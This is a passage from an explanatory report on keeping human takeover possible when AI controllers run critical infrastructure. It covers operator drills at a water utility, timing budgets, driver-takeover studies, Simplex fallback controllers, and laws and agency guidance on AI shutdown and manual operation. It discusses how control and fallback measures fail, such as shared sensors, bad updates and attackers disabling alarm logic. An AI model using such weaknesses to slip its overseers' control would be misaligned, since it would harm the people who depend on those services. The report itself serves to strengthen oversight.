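| Once a year, each operator | Run the station by hand for an eight-hour shift | Tank between 40% and 80% throughout, with the level written down every half hour |
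| Twice a year, whoever is on call | Unannounced call-out, once at night | Pump running in hand within 60 minutes of the alarm |
| June | Tabletop exercise on two weeks without the controller | A rota with names for all 14 days and one person who decides on water restrictions |
| November | 24 hours with the PLC and network off, in three shifts of two people, followed by a return to automatic | Tank between 40% and 80%, level and trend passed on at each handover, no unexpected start or stop on return |

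New operators would repeat the manual start and the diagnosis about a month after first learning them, then join the quarterly schedule.

If the tank is at 60% when the eight-hour shift begins, the operator has to act only three times, and the hard part is remembering the second and third actions. She starts the pump, and the level reaches 80% after two hours and 40 minutes. She then stops the pump, and the town draws the tank down to 40% in a little over three hours. She starts the pump again and hands over at 56%. A trainer ends the exercise if the level falls to 30%, when the town still has more than two hours of water.

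For the call-outs, the supervisor triggers the alarm while the tank is at least 70% full and waits at the station. The controller keeps running the pump until the operator arrives, so a slow response does no harm. The operator should drive normally, because a drill isn't worth risking a road accident.

The 60-minute limit is based on the alarm at 25%. At that level the tank holds two hours of water with the pump off, so an operator who needs one hour has 250 cubic metres left when the pump starts. An hour would be too long if a main burst and lost another 500 cubic metres an hour, because the tank would be empty 40 minutes after the alarm. An operator who passes the drill has shown that she can handle an ordinary controller failure. To handle a burst main, the utility needs an earlier alarm or somebody who can close a valve nearer the leak.

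An operator who fails the manual start repeats it within a month and doesn't work alone until she passes. If several people fail at the same step, the supervisor should suspect the procedure or the equipment before blaming the operators.

The whole programme takes about 230 person-hours a year, or 23 for each operator, plus the trainer's time. More than a third of those hours are manual shifts, when the operators would have been at work anyway.

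### Measuring readiness

The utility can measure its readiness by the share of shifts with at least one person who has passed the manual start in the past three months and run a full manual shift in the past year. This is more useful than the number of completed sessions, which doesn't show whether anyone on a given shift could take over. If the share is 90%, no one on duty meets both requirements on about two nights in every three weeks.

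The utility learns more from call-out times if it compares them with the time available. Suppose the slower of the year's two call-outs took 75 minutes. If the town had two hours of water left when the alarm sounded, the margin was 45 minutes. The average can hide the slower time, which matters because the town depends on whoever is on call. The records should also show how the time was spent. If the operator spent 40 of the 75 minutes looking for someone to authorise the takeover, more practice with the manual control won't shorten that delay.

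The programme also produces data about human error. Ten operators who each start the pump four times a year make 40 attempts. If all succeed, the utility can say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 7% of such starts fail, and less than four years of clean starts would bring that figure below 2%. But the same ten people repeat these starts and know when they are coming, so the results measure only a small part of ph, the chance that people fail in a real takeover. The unannounced call-outs are much closer to a real takeover, but two a year, one of them at night, will never be enough to give a reliable percentage.

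If everyone passes every exercise, the faults may be too familiar or somebody may be warning the shift. The utility can check by comparing operators' times in announced and unannounced exercises, and by looking at how often exercises find something to repair. Results also become less reliable if a failed drill counts against an operator's pay. The trainer will be tempted to help her a little, and the supervisor will wrongly conclude from the log that she started the pump alone.

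## When is human takeover too slow or too large a task?

Practice shortens some steps of a manual takeover, but the time available depends on the process being controlled. An operator who passes every call-out drill can still be unable to maintain a town's water supply if a real failure leaves her less time than the drill did.

### What has to fit inside the time budget

The time available for a takeover has to cover five steps: a person or a system detects the problem, a person decides to take over, reaches the controls, and operates them, and the process responds.

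Suppose the utility also supplies villages from smaller stations. A full village tank holds 400 cubic metres above the minimum level, below which the water is reserved for fires, and the village uses 100 an hour. If the tank is full and the controller then wrongly keeps the pump off, operators have four hours to get it running before the water falls to the minimum level.

| Step | At the village station | Minutes |
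|---|---|---|
| Detection | An alarm sounds when 200 cubic metres are left above the minimum | 120 |
| Decision | The operator on call checks the readings and decides to go | 15 |
| Travel and access | She drives there and unlocks the door | 50 |
| Action | She turns the knob to hand and checks current and pressure | 10 |
| Process response | The flow builds up and the level stops falling | 5 |
| Total | | 200 |

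She has 40 minutes to spare. Detection takes longer than the other four steps together, so the easiest way to save more time is to set the alarm to go off earlier. Setting it at 300 cubic metres would save an hour, while halving the time taken by the other four steps would save only 40 minutes.

The time available also changes with the weather. On a hot day the village might use 200 cubic metres an hour, and the full tank would last two hours. The alarm would sound with one hour left, but the operator needs 80 minutes from the alarm, so she would be 20 minutes late even if she worked as well as before.

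In a power station, the time available for takeover can be about a second. Steam drives a turbine, which turns a generator, and the load on the generator holds the turbine's speed steady. If the generator suddenly disconnects from the grid at full output, the steam's power speeds up the rotor. Suppose the rotor stores as much energy as the turbine produces in five seconds, which is typical for a large machine. Stored energy grows with the square of speed, so a rotor turning 10% too fast holds 21% more energy. The turbine supplies that extra energy in 0.21 × 5 = 1.05 seconds.

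Steam turbines commonly have an automatic trip set at around 110% of normal speed, because much higher speeds can tear the rotor apart. The trip closes the steam valves in a fraction of a second, but steam already past the valves still pushes the rotor a little faster. No operator could notice the rising speed, recognize the danger and press a button in that time. A manual trip button is still useful for problems that develop over minutes, such as rising vibration.

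### How quickly drivers take over

Drivers have several seconds to take over, which puts driving between the pump and the turbine. Researchers have timed many of these takeovers, but most of the experiments used a simulator with scripted automation, so they are evidence about people, not about how any AI system fails.

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 520 average takeover times from 129 studies. The studies counted takeover time from the request to take over, or from the event that called for it, until the driver braked, steered or pressed a button. The averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72. In one of the fastest experiments, drivers only had to brake for a red stop sign and still took 0.87 seconds, which would use up most of the time available for the turbine.

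Takeover times varied greatly with circumstances. Holding a device such as a phone added 1.33 seconds on average, and drivers were one second faster on their second takeover. They also took 1.35 seconds longer when they had more time available, so an average partly measures how long people choose to take. The longest average takeover time came from an experiment with a 60-second countdown.

Averages are a poor basis for a safety limit because the slowest people cause the accidents. In *Transition from automated to manual driving*, slides on the same meta-analysis, Martens and Zhang (2020) point out that individual drivers could have been much slower than the averages, and that the analysis covered takeover time but not takeover quality.

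In a British simulator study, the time drivers took to take over from an automated car varied widely. The Department for Transport's *Regaining Situational Awareness as a User in Charge* (2025) analysed 87 drivers who read, ate, drank or used a phone until the car asked them to take over. The rules for automated lane keeping give a driver ten seconds to respond, but these drivers didn't know that and had up to 30 seconds. Average times were mostly between three and five seconds, but single takeovers ranged from 0.70 to 24.40 seconds. At the larger of two test sites, drivers who had been playing a game on a handheld phone averaged 4.58 seconds, with a standard deviation of 3.18. If their times follow a log-normal curve, which has a long tail of slow responses, about 6% of these drivers would miss the ten-second limit.

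#### Touching the controls and understanding the situation

Some drivers in the British study took over quickly because they didn't stop their other activity first. At the larger site, 88% of the drivers with a handheld phone hadn't fully put the game away when they took control. The figure was 17% at the smaller site, where drivers had to say "Ready to drive" before a researcher gave them control. That requirement may have made them finish with the game first, although the sites differed in other ways too. Few drivers at either site checked their mirrors.

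Kuehn, Vogelpohl and Vollrath, in *Takeover Times in Highly Automated Driving (Level 3)*, timed each stage of a takeover in a simulator with 60 drivers. After a highly distracting task, 90% of drivers had their hands on the wheel and feet on the pedals within six to seven seconds, and had switched off the automation within seven to eight. They took 12 to 15 seconds to first glance at the mirror and speedometer, which the researchers treated as a sign that drivers were forming a picture of the traffic. At 120 kilometres an hour, a car travels roughly 200 metres between switching off the automation and those glances.

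*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026), a review of 100 articles, makes a similar distinction between being physically ready and consciously controlling the car. It counts a takeover as complete at the first deliberate input, usually when the steering wheel turns more than two degrees or the brake pedal moves more than 10%. Even that shows only that the driver has begun to act, and she may have chosen the wrong action.

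In *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2025), drivers who were more aware of the situation looked up and switched modes sooner, but awareness added little to predictions of when they made their first conscious input. That timing depended more on their spare mental capacity.

#### How much time to allow

Liang and colleagues propose that a car should predict how long its driver will need to take over and then add a buffer. In studies that recommended a time budget, drivers took an average of 2.65 seconds to take over, and the recommended budget left another 6.00 seconds. The recommended budgets ranged from 5 to 15 seconds. More time isn't always better, because a driver who sees no danger yet may treat an early request as a false alarm.

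The six-second buffer may be too small. In eight of the ten studies used to calculate it, the recommended time budget matched or exceeded the longest one the researchers had tested, so they couldn't tell whether a longer one would have been safer.

Evidence from real roads shows why a buffer is necessary. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, collected 16,446 recordings of 364 drivers taking over from driver assistance, in which the system steers and controls speed while the driver watches the road. They looked closely at 2,031 takeovers in which the car was closing on the vehicle ahead when the system disengaged. For each, they calculated the time to collision, or how long the two vehicles would take to collide at their current speeds. In 78.5% of these takeovers, the minimum time to collision was lower in the five seconds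 after disengagement than in the five seconds before. When drivers braked, the average time to collision kept falling for about 1.2 seconds after disengagement.

This doesn't show that taking over made matters worse, because drivers intervene when a gap is already shrinking, and the assistance might have let it shrink further. But the danger can still grow after a person takes control, so the time budget has to include the process's response as well as the person's action.

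These driver takeover times don't apply to a waterworks, because a driver already sits at the controls and probably drove by hand last week. The delay between acting and understanding probably does apply, and it may be much longer in a plant, as Bainbridge's account of operators arriving early for their shifts suggests. The town's operator can turn the knob within a minute of arriving, but she may need to watch the gauge for half an hour before she knows whether the tank is falling because of demand or a burst main.

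### Too many stations at once

One village station is easy to run by hand, but suppose the utility has 60 of them and a bad software update makes the AI controller useless at all of them. At each station, the pump delivers 200 cubic metres an hour and the village uses 100. A crew that starts the pump when the tank is at its minimum has to stop it four hours later, when the tank is full, and start it again four hours after that, so every station needs a visit every four hours.

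If a visit takes 40 minutes, including the drive from the previous station, the workload is:

60 stations × 40 minutes = 2,400 minutes, or 40 crew-hours, in every four-hour round

40 crew-hours ÷ 4 hours = 10 crews working at the same time

10 crews × 24 hours ÷ 8 hours = 30 crew shifts a day

The crews get no breaks, and one flat tyre puts a crew behind for the rest of the shift. If each person works 40 hours a week, the utility needs 42 people for one-person crews or 84 for two-person crews. It installed the controller partly to avoid employing these people.

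Even if every tank is full when the controller fails, the crews have only four hours to reach all 60 stations in the first round. If the utility takes an hour to realise what has happened and call people in, each crew has time for four visits before the first tanks reach their minimum. The utility then needs 15 crews for that round, although ten could keep up afterwards.

Practice can't solve this problem, because ten crews would be too few for the first round even if every operator performed perfectly. The Ukrainian crews also had many sites to reach, but a closed breaker stays closed, so they didn't have to return every few hours.

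If each station has a float switch, a crew needs to visit it only once, to turn a selector from the AI to the floats. The whole job takes 40 crew-hours, instead of 240 every day. If the stations can change over to the floats by themselves, the crews don't have to hurry and need to visit only the stations where the floats have failed.

### Processes that nobody can stabilise by hand

Some processes change too fast for a person to control, even one with nothing else to do. When someone balances a stick upright on a fingertip, the stick falls faster the further it leans, so a small lean grows exponentially. A person takes about a fifth of a second to react to what they see. In that time, the lean of a metre-long stick roughly doubles, which most people can learn to correct. The lean of a 15-centimetre pencil grows about sevenfold, so the correction is far too small by the time the hand moves.

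A designer can compare any unstable process with human reaction time in this way. If errors grow severalfold before a person can respond, training won't make manual control possible. Delay can also make manual control fail in slower processes, as when an operator overcorrects the chlorine dose.

When a machine needs corrections faster than a person can make them, engineers use a second automatic controller as the fallback. NASA's X-29, an experimental aircraft of the 1980s with forward-swept wings, was so unstable that its computers corrected its flight up to 40 times a second. It had three digital flight computers, with three analogue ones as backups. The pilot chose where to go, but could not have kept the aircraft in the air using controls connected directly to the control surfaces.

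### Safe states and fallback controllers

When people are too slow, the simplest replacement is an automatic device that puts the process into a safe state, as the turbine's trip does. It needs only one measurement and one action, so engineers can test it thoroughly. It works only if a safe state exists. A tripped turbine is safe for the people beside it, but the grid loses a power station, and if many trip together they cause a blackout.

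A process that has to keep running, such as the village's water supply, needs a fallback controller. The best-known design is Simplex, which the computer scientist Lui Sha described in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001). It has a complex controller that performs well but nobody can fully verify, a simple controller that engineers understand thoroughly, and a small decision unit that chooses between them. Sha's real-world example was the Boeing 777, whose secondary flight controller used control laws developed for the older 747. The design also suits neural networks, though Sha wasn't writing about them, because it treats the complex controller as a black box.

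The decision unit calculates whether the simple controller could still rescue the process, so it doesn't have to judge whether the complex controller is faulty. The states from which the simple controller could rescue the process form the recovery region, which is smaller than the set of currently safe states.

Suppose the utility reserves the last 200 cubic metres of the town's 2,000-cubic-metre tank for fires, and the town uses 550 cubic metres an hour during a two-hour morning peak. The fallback controller runs the pump at 400 cubic metres an hour, but it may start up to six minutes late because the motor must stay off for a while between starts.

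- The town uses 2 × 550 = 1,100 cubic metres during the peak.
- The pump delivers 1.9 × 400 = 760.
- The tank loses 340, so it must hold at least 200 + 340 = 540 when the peak begins.

If a tank holds 400 cubic metres when the peak is about to begin, the fallback can no longer protect the 200-cubic-metre reserve, because the level will fall to 60 even if the pump runs as planned. To absorb that fall of 340 and keep the reserve, the tank must hold at least 540 cubic metres, which is therefore the lower limit of the recovery region. A similar calculation sets an upper limit just below the brim.

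The switching rule follows from this. Once a minute, the decision unit reads the level from its own sensor and works out the worst that could happen before its next check. The town can draw about nine cubic metres in a minute, so the unit switches the pump to the fallback at 549 cubic metres. Until then, the AI can vary the level freely.

For a machine with many interacting variables, engineers look for a quantity, similar to energy, that always falls while the simple controller is in charge. They find the largest value of this quantity below which every state is within the safety limits, and switch to the simple controller before the quantity reaches that value. Because the quantity falls after the switch, the machine stays within the limits. Finding such a quantity for an aircraft takes considerable mathematics, and for a whole chemical plant it may be impossible.

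A confident but wrong command from the AI doesn't affect the switching rule, because the decision unit uses only the water level. This leaves the utility with unused capacity, since the AI can't use the bottom 27% of the tank to save on electricity, even on days when it would have been right to do so.

Simplex also protects only against dangers its designers specified. Rapid switching can still burn out the motor while the level stays well inside the region. If a main bursts, the assumed peak and the limit of 540 are both wrong. The sensor, decision unit and pump must also all work, and the decision unit adds another shared part on the path to the motor.

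### How automatic protection buys time

Automatic protection can act first and give people time to take over. In the earlier example of a burst main, the town's half-full tank lasts just under three hours with the pump running, but only an hour and 20 minutes with it off. A float switch that starts the pump at once gives somebody an extra hour and a half to find the burst and close a valve.

Reactor designers plan for operators being slow to take over. The safety analysis of the EPR assumes that operators take no action from the control room for the first 30 minutes after a clear sign of an accident, and none elsewhere in the plant for the first hour. Automatic systems must be able to keep the plant safe without them during that time, although operators may act sooner.

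Cars can do the same to a lesser extent. If the driver doesn't respond to an automated lane-keeping system, the car slows down and stops in its lane. This helps a driver who has fallen asleep, but a stationary car on a motorway is itself dangerous, so stopping gains only limited time.

The protection has to raise an alarm when it acts. If a float switch corrects the AI's errors every night without an alarm, the tank stays full and nobody learns that the AI has failed until the switch sticks.

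### A person or a simple machine as the last resort

Engineers who want a person as the last resort point out that any automatic fallback depends on its designer's assumptions. The town's decision unit, for example, assumes a peak of 550 cubic metres an hour. When a main bursts, a person can recognise that something new has happened, telephone a factory to ask it to stop drawing water, and close a valve that no controller can reach. The Ukrainian crews succeeded against an attack for which their companies had no plan, and a simple controller probably could not have done so.

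Simple automation is probably more reliable than human takeover for the task it was built for, as others argue. A float switch works as well at night as during the day, while an operator may fail one takeover in ten. Operators can also interfere with automation that is working correctly, as they did at Three Mile Island when they reduced the flow of emergency cooling water.

Rushing a takeover may make it more dangerous. According to a summary by NRSO, a road safety observatory in Athens, Sekadakis and Yannis combined 51 studies of takeovers in cars and found that shorter takeover times went with harder braking or acceleration, sharper sideways movement and more wandering within the lane. This correlation doesn't show that rushing causes rough driving, because an emergency could cause both. But a designer who measures only how fast people take over may reward bad takeovers.

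*Flip-Team* (Banik and Hovakimyan, 2026) models part of this dispute mathematically. In the model, a person's attempt to override an autonomous system succeeds with probability p and has a cost h, which includes the mental effort and the risk of the transition. If the system doesn't hand over control on its own, an override is worth trying only when human control would be better by at least h/p. Suppose a call-out to the village costs £100 and succeeds nine times in ten. It is worthwhile if leaving the controller in charge would cost at least £111 more than running the pump by hand.

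The rule also shows why "worth trying" is a weak standard. If someone beside an overspeeding turbine had only one chance in a thousand of stopping it in time, pressing the button would still be sensible, because it costs almost nothing and a turbine costs millions. The model is theoretical and uses no data from human operators, and it assumes that everyone knows the costs and probabilities.

Much of the disagreement disappears once the process is specified. A person can be the main fallback if the slowest likely operator can take over well within the time available, and if there are enough people to handle all the takeovers a single cause could require at once. Otherwise, an automatic device has to act first.

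| Process | Time available | What should act first | What people should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turbine overspeed | About 1 second | Automatic trip to a safe state | Find the cause and decide when to restart |
| Unstable aircraft | A fraction of a second | A second, simpler flight controller | Choose where to go and land early |
| Car with a distracted driver | Often 5–15 seconds | Automatic slowing, with a request to the driver | Take over once they understand the traffic |
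| One village pump | 4 hours from a full tank | A person, or a float switch if the utility has one | Run the pump and look for the fault |
| 60 village pumps | 4 hours for all of them | A float switch at each station | Visit the stations where the floats have failed |
| Burst main | 1–3 hours from a half-full tank | A float switch that starts the pump | Find the burst and close a valve |

The designer still has to decide whether a person may overrule the automatic fallback. The operator at the pumping station should be able to, because the float may be stuck and she has hours to correct a mistake. Nobody should be able to hold the turbine's steam valves open against the overspeed trip, because a wrong decision would destroy the machine before anyone could reverse it.

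## What do laws and official guidance require?

Few laws deal with taking over from AI, so designers usually decide whether an operator may overrule an automatic fallback. The nuclear, shipping, grid and airline rules described earlier are mostly binding, but regulators wrote each for one industry and for older automation. Newer texts on AI and cyberattacks apply more widely, but most are only advice.

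Laws and guidance also differ in what the operator must be able to do. A duty to be able to stop an AI system is much weaker than a duty to keep the service running without it. For example, a water utility could meet the first duty by shutting off an AI-controlled pump, even if that left the town without water.

### The duty that Montana removed

In 2025, Montana's lawmakers considered a bill that contained both duties. Daniel Zolnikov, a Republican state senator, introduced it as SB 212, mainly to protect people's freedom to own and use computers. Under the Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025), the state and its cities may restrict that freedom only where this is demonstrably necessary for a compelling public interest. As introduced, the bill also gave organisations that use AI to control critical infrastructure three duties:

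- They had to be able to disable the AI's control and "revert to human control within a reasonable amount of time".
- In a full shutdown, they had to consider the disruption it might cause.
- They had to test a risk management policy and review it every year. The policy had to include a fallback mechanism so that they could continue operating without the AI.

The bill would have covered stopping, takeover and continued operation, but it didn't require the fallback to be independent of the AI's network or sensors, or require anyone to train operators. It also left "reasonable" undefined. A reasonable time might be an hour or two for the town's pump, but nobody could take over an overspeeding turbine in time.

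The Montana Legislature amended the bill to replace all three duties with a duty to write a policy, and Governor Greg Gianforte signed it on 16 April 2025, according to MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom* (2025). The version that the Legislature passed requires the organisation to write a "reasonable" risk management policy after it deploys the AI, but sets no deadline. The organisation must consider a recognised framework, such as NIST's, when writing the policy. The act doesn't require a fallback, a test or a yearly review, and a plan prepared under federal requirements counts as compliance. The same wording is now in the state's statute book, the Montana Code Annotated, under *Infrastructure controlled by critical artificial intelligence system* (2025).

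The amendment also narrowed which AI systems the act covers. The act still applies to 22 categories of facility, including water systems, but only where the AI makes a "consequential decision" or is a substantial factor in one. As MultiState points out, the act doesn't define "consequential decision". In Colorado's 2024 AI law, the phrase meant decisions about people, such as whether they get a loan or a job. If a court read Montana's act the same way, a controller that only switches a pump might not be covered.

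The introduced bill also listed the return of infrastructure to human control as an example of a compelling public interest, but the enacted version lists only the development of a risk management policy. The list isn't exhaustive, so a city that wants a stricter rule could still argue that manual control of a privately owned waterworks is a compelling interest, but it can no longer cite a matching example in the act.

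Some summaries still describe the removed duty as law. The Mackinac Center's *Right to Compute Moves Forward in Other States* (2026), from a free-market think tank in Michigan, says that Montana requires a shutdown mechanism with a return to human control, and an annual risk review. It also quotes the act's main rule as including the words "in public health or safety", which appear in the introduced bill but not in the enacted one, so the writer probably worked from the wrong version. Relying on this summary would lead a utility to overestimate its legal duties and Montana residents to overestimate their protection.

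#### Versions in other states

No other state seems to have enacted either version of the infrastructure duty. *Right to Compute Explained*, by Barkley and Chinault of the Abundance Institute, lists the bills that were under consideration in early 2026. The institute campaigns for such laws. Ohio's H.B. 392 and South Carolina's H. 4657 would both require risk management policies for infrastructure controlled by AI, as Montana's enacted text does. New Hampshire had a bill pending, H.B. 1124, after its House rejected a constitutional amendment on the same subject. Gizmodo's *Right-to-Compute Laws Are Spreading Across the US, as Electricity Bills Skyrocket* adds South Dakota to the states that have considered similar bills.

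Other states may adopt an even weaker version. The American Legislative Exchange Council drafts model bills for state lawmakers to copy. Its *Right to Compute Act* omits the section on infrastructure and keeps the risk management policy only as an example of a compelling public interest. A state that copied the model word for word would place no duty on a utility that uses AI.

Barkley and Chinault, who support these laws, write that lawmakers can require "human override mechanisms" for critical infrastructure without undermining the right to compute. The duty Montana dropped would therefore be compatible with that right as they describe it.

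### The stop function in the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Providers are the companies that develop AI systems or sell them under their own name. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people who oversee a system must be able to understand its limits and to disregard, override or reverse its output. They must also be able to halt it "in a safe state" with a stop button or a similar procedure.

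The act doesn't define a safe state, and the duty concerns the AI system rather than the equipment it controls. If the town's operator presses stop and the controller shuts down cleanly, the provider could argue that the stop function has worked, even if the pump stays off and the tank empties. A regulator could reject that argument by citing the duty to minimise risks to health and safety. But Article 14 doesn't require the provider or the utility to show that anyone can run the pump afterwards.

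#### Which infrastructure systems are covered

The act's list of high-risk uses includes AI used as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure or road traffic, or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. The introductory text describes safety components as systems that directly protect infrastructure or people but aren't needed for the infrastructure to function. Its examples are systems that monitor water pressure and systems that control fire alarms in cloud computing centres.

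By that description, an AI that watches for dangerous pressure is covered, but the AI that decides when to run the pump might not be, because it is part of normal operation. However, the definition in the act's 2024 text also includes components whose failure endangers people's health or safety. A controller that can leave a town without water arguably fits. The utility would have to ask a lawyer whether it does, because that could determine whether Article 14 applies to the system that most needs a fallback.

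#### Independence and training

Article 14 of the EU AI Act doesn't require an independent channel. It allows a stop button "or a similar procedure", so a button on the controller's own screen seems to comply, even though it can fail together with the software. The article also requires that people can "effectively" oversee the system, which gives a regulator some room to ask for more. The act's article on robustness mentions backup and fail-safe plans, but only as one way a provider may make a system robust.

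Another article requires the organisation that uses the AI to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The authority helps an operator who hesitates, because she needs it to override the controller. The article doesn't mention practice in running the equipment by hand.

#### When the duty applies

These duties were due to apply to the listed uses from 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, entered into force on 27 July and postponed them. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the duties for high-risk systems now apply from 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, including infrastructure, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate. Under the 2024 text, most systems already on the market when the duties begin are exempt until their design changes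 significantly. A European waterworks that installs an AI controller in 2026 may therefore not come under Article 14 for years.

### The nine agencies' principles on AI

The most specific official advice on AI in industrial control dates from December 2025. CISA and ASD's ACSC wrote it with seven other agencies from the United States, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. They advise operators to give every process involving AI failsafe mechanisms that "revert to traditional automation or manual". They also advise operators to set thresholds for returning to non-AI systems, for example when the AI's output falls below a safety limit, and to include ways to bypass or replace the AI in their emergency plans.

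Because that advice says "or", a utility could follow it by installing only a float switch, and then have nobody who can run the pump when the float sticks. This flexibility is sensible when a process is too fast for people to control, but for a slow process, a utility would do better to treat both options as required.

A threshold check can miss a fault if it uses the same sensor reading as the AI. When the tank reading froze at 80% in the earlier example, the controller's output would have passed any such check. The agencies suggest training staff to check the AI against their own senses and other sensors, including vibration, temperature and voltage readings, but they don't recommend that these sensors have separate wiring or power.

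The agencies warn that heavy reliance on AI may cause staff to lose the manual skills they need when it fails. They recommend training in the basics of AI, practice in checking its output, clear written procedures and AI systems that explain their decisions. They want staff to "maintain operational competencies alongside AI systems", but don't recommend any drill in which staff run the plant without the AI. They also claim that keeping people involved in decisions maintains their training. This is doubtful if involvement means approving what the AI proposes, since Bainbridge argued that watching automation gives little practice in doing its work.

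Some of their advice could prevent the problem. They recommend limiting the AI's active control of equipment without human involvement, because trouble can escalate before operators notice it. They also suggest that buyers negotiate the right to switch off AI features and ask whether a product can run without a continuous internet connection. A utility has the most bargaining power over such terms before it signs the contract.

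CISA and ASD's ACSC state that the document imposes no requirements. They also note that current international AI standards mostly suit office systems rather than industrial ones.

### The 2025 American fact sheet

The plainest official advice to practise manual operation doesn't mention AI. *Primary Mitigations to Reduce Cyber Threats to Operational Technology* (May 2025), a three-page fact sheet that CISA wrote with the FBI and the American environment and energy departments, ends with a recommendation to "practice and maintain the ability to operate OT systems manually". Its other four recommendations are about keeping intruders out, such as by changing default passwords and taking equipment off the public internet.

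The four agencies say an organisation needs manual controls to restore operations quickly after an incident. They recommend routine tests of backups, standby systems and fail-safe mechanisms so that manual operation is safe when needed. But they don't suggest how often or how long to practise, or how well operators should perform, so a utility could follow the advice with one easy drill a year.

Later attacks strengthened the case for independent alarms as well as manual controls. ComplexDiscovery's *The new negligence baseline* describes a July 2026 US government warning that attackers linked to Iran had altered programmable controllers at water, energy and government sites. The changes disabled shutdown and alarm logic, so equipment could become unsafe without alerting anyone. Being able to run a pump by hand helps little if the only alarm is inside the controller that the attackers changed.

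### CI Fortify and the three-month goal

CI Fortify is guidance on keeping essential services running while cut off from other networks. It began in Australia in 2025, and CISA launched an American version in May 2026. Agencies from five countries published a joint technical guide that July.

#### Australia, 2025

*CI Fortify*, from the Australian Signals Directorate, an intelligence agency, encourages operators to be able to isolate their vital systems for three months while maintaining critical services, and to rebuild those systems completely if isolation comes too late. During isolation, automated tasks that cross between the isolated network and other networks will most likely become manual.

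Operating in isolation is different from running equipment by hand. At the town's waterworks, the PLC could keep running the pump automatically, but staff would have to type in the price forecasts that the controller normally gets from outside, or do without them. For a utility whose AI runs in the cloud, however, the goal implies three months of control by some other means, although the agency doesn't present it that way.

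The town's utility could not sustain purely manual control for three months, because its ten operators could staff both the pump and the tank for only a week or two. For most of that time, the utility would need float switches or another simple controller, with people ready to take over from it.

In iTnews' *ASD to critical infrastructure ops*, Heidi Hutchison, a senior official at the agency, explained the choice of three months. She said a business can manage without its billing system for a week or two, but planning for three months forces it to work out which systems it needs. The figure seems to be intended as a planning aid rather than an estimate of how long a crisis would last.

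#### The United States, May 2026

CISA's guidance assumes a conflict in which attackers are already inside the plant's network and the internet, vendors and other outside services may be unreliable. It calls for plans that support safe isolated operation "for weeks to months", according to Cybersecurity Dive.

CISA's CI Fortify initiative also goes further than the Australian text on rehearsal. SecurityWeek's *CISA Launches ‘CI Fortify’ to Prepare Critical Infrastructure for Geopolitical Cyber Conflict* reports that operators should regularly rehearse restoring damaged components or switching to manual operation. Crowell & Moring's *CISA's CI Fortify Initiative Signals New Expectations for Critical Infrastructure Resilience*, a law firm's note to clients, interprets this as a call for tabletop exercises and drills, not just written plans, though only the drills would test the switches.

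#### The joint guide, July 2026

The joint guide, the Australian Signals Directorate's *CI Fortify* (2026), is much more useful to network engineers than to pump operators. It sets out six steps, from listing vital systems to testing an isolation plan, and most of its detail concerns cables, routers and encryption. Physically separate systems must not share any switches, routers or computers with other networks, and nobody should be able to control their backup power from a less critical network.

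The agencies warn that isolation "will trigger manual processes" and that organisations must consider how to operate in this state "for an extended period". They don't specify a number of months; iTnews attributes the three-month target to this guide, but it comes from the 2025 Australian text. The agencies don't ask for manual drills, operator training or a minimum number of staff. They explain that "must" in the guide marks best practice, so the guide creates no legal duty.

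Several of its recommendations would still help with a takeover. Operators should set a target for the service they have to deliver, based on what their most important customers need. If the town's utility decided that hospitals and homes could manage with 100 cubic metres an hour instead of 250, and could hold demand to that level, a half-full tank would last ten hours instead of four. Operators should arrange emergency communications for staff and keep a paper copy of the isolation plan. They should also expect to compete with other utilities for fuel, chemicals and technicians, which matters to a waterworks that would need chlorine for months.

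The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend testing the isolation of all vital systems together, because testing only some of them may miss a shared dependency. A control room might pass a test on its own but fail in a real isolation because the login server is in the office network. Testing all the systems together could also show whether the plant can run without a cloud-based AI. An AI installed inside the isolated network would keep working during the test, so the test wouldn't show whether anyone can run the plant without it.

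### Cost and feasibility

Critics of CI Fortify mostly accept its aim but doubt that operators can afford it. ComplexDiscovery reports objections to the American launch from Richard Forno, of the UMBC Cybersecurity Institute, and James Winebrenner, who runs the network security company Elisity. Forno said organisations should have adopted this kind of planning long ago, and that it requires keeping expensive resources on standby. Winebrenner said the doctrine was right but the investment to carry it out was missing. He added that operators can't plan to work without outside suppliers until they can list them. Elisity sells products for separating networks, so he has an interest in such spending.

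Hutchison acknowledged in iTnews that operators will have to invest and may have to change how their systems fit together, but said early publication lets them include the work in existing multi-year investment plans. The joint guide also treats separation as a series of gradual improvements. One step is to record every outside connection and supplier, which is the list Winebrenner wanted. Neither early publication nor the guide provides funding. For a small utility, manual controls may be the cheaper part of the work, since rewiring a knob costs far less than building a separate network.

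The Australian Signals Directorate acknowledges that complete isolation is also impractical for services that depend on the internet and for sites spread over a wide area. The town's tank and pumping station, for example, might communicate over a telephone company's network. In such cases the agencies recommend strong encryption, tighter protection of the boundary and the ability to rebuild systems quickly. They also warn that isolated systems miss security updates and that staff have to carry data in on portable drives that may be infected.

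Duncan Greatwood, chief executive of the security company Xage, objected in SecurityWeek that isolation isn't enough if an organisation lacks control inside its own network, because attackers may have entered long before anyone disconnects it. CISA addresses this in the recovery half of its programme, which includes switching to manual operation.

#### Voluntary advice in court

Official advice can gain legal weight without becoming law. The law firm Crowell & Moring, quoted by ComplexDiscovery, told clients that CISA's programme sets a baseline "that will be difficult to ignore post-incident". After a long outage, a lawyer or an insurer could ask why a utility had no tested plan when several governments had recommended one. But the firm earns money by advising companies on such risks, and ComplexDiscovery notes that no court or regulator has yet adopted the guidance as a standard for negligence.

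Governments could also turn the advice into rules. According to iTnews, the Australian agency has no enforcement powers, and the Department of Home Affairs would decide whether to make the advice binding. In the United States, pipeline operators already have to separate their networks so that the physical equipment keeps running when office computers are compromised. This rule protects the automation from attack, but it doesn't ensure that people can run the equipment without it.

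### The requirements side by side

In the table, "training" and "testing" refer to manual operation unless the entry names something else.

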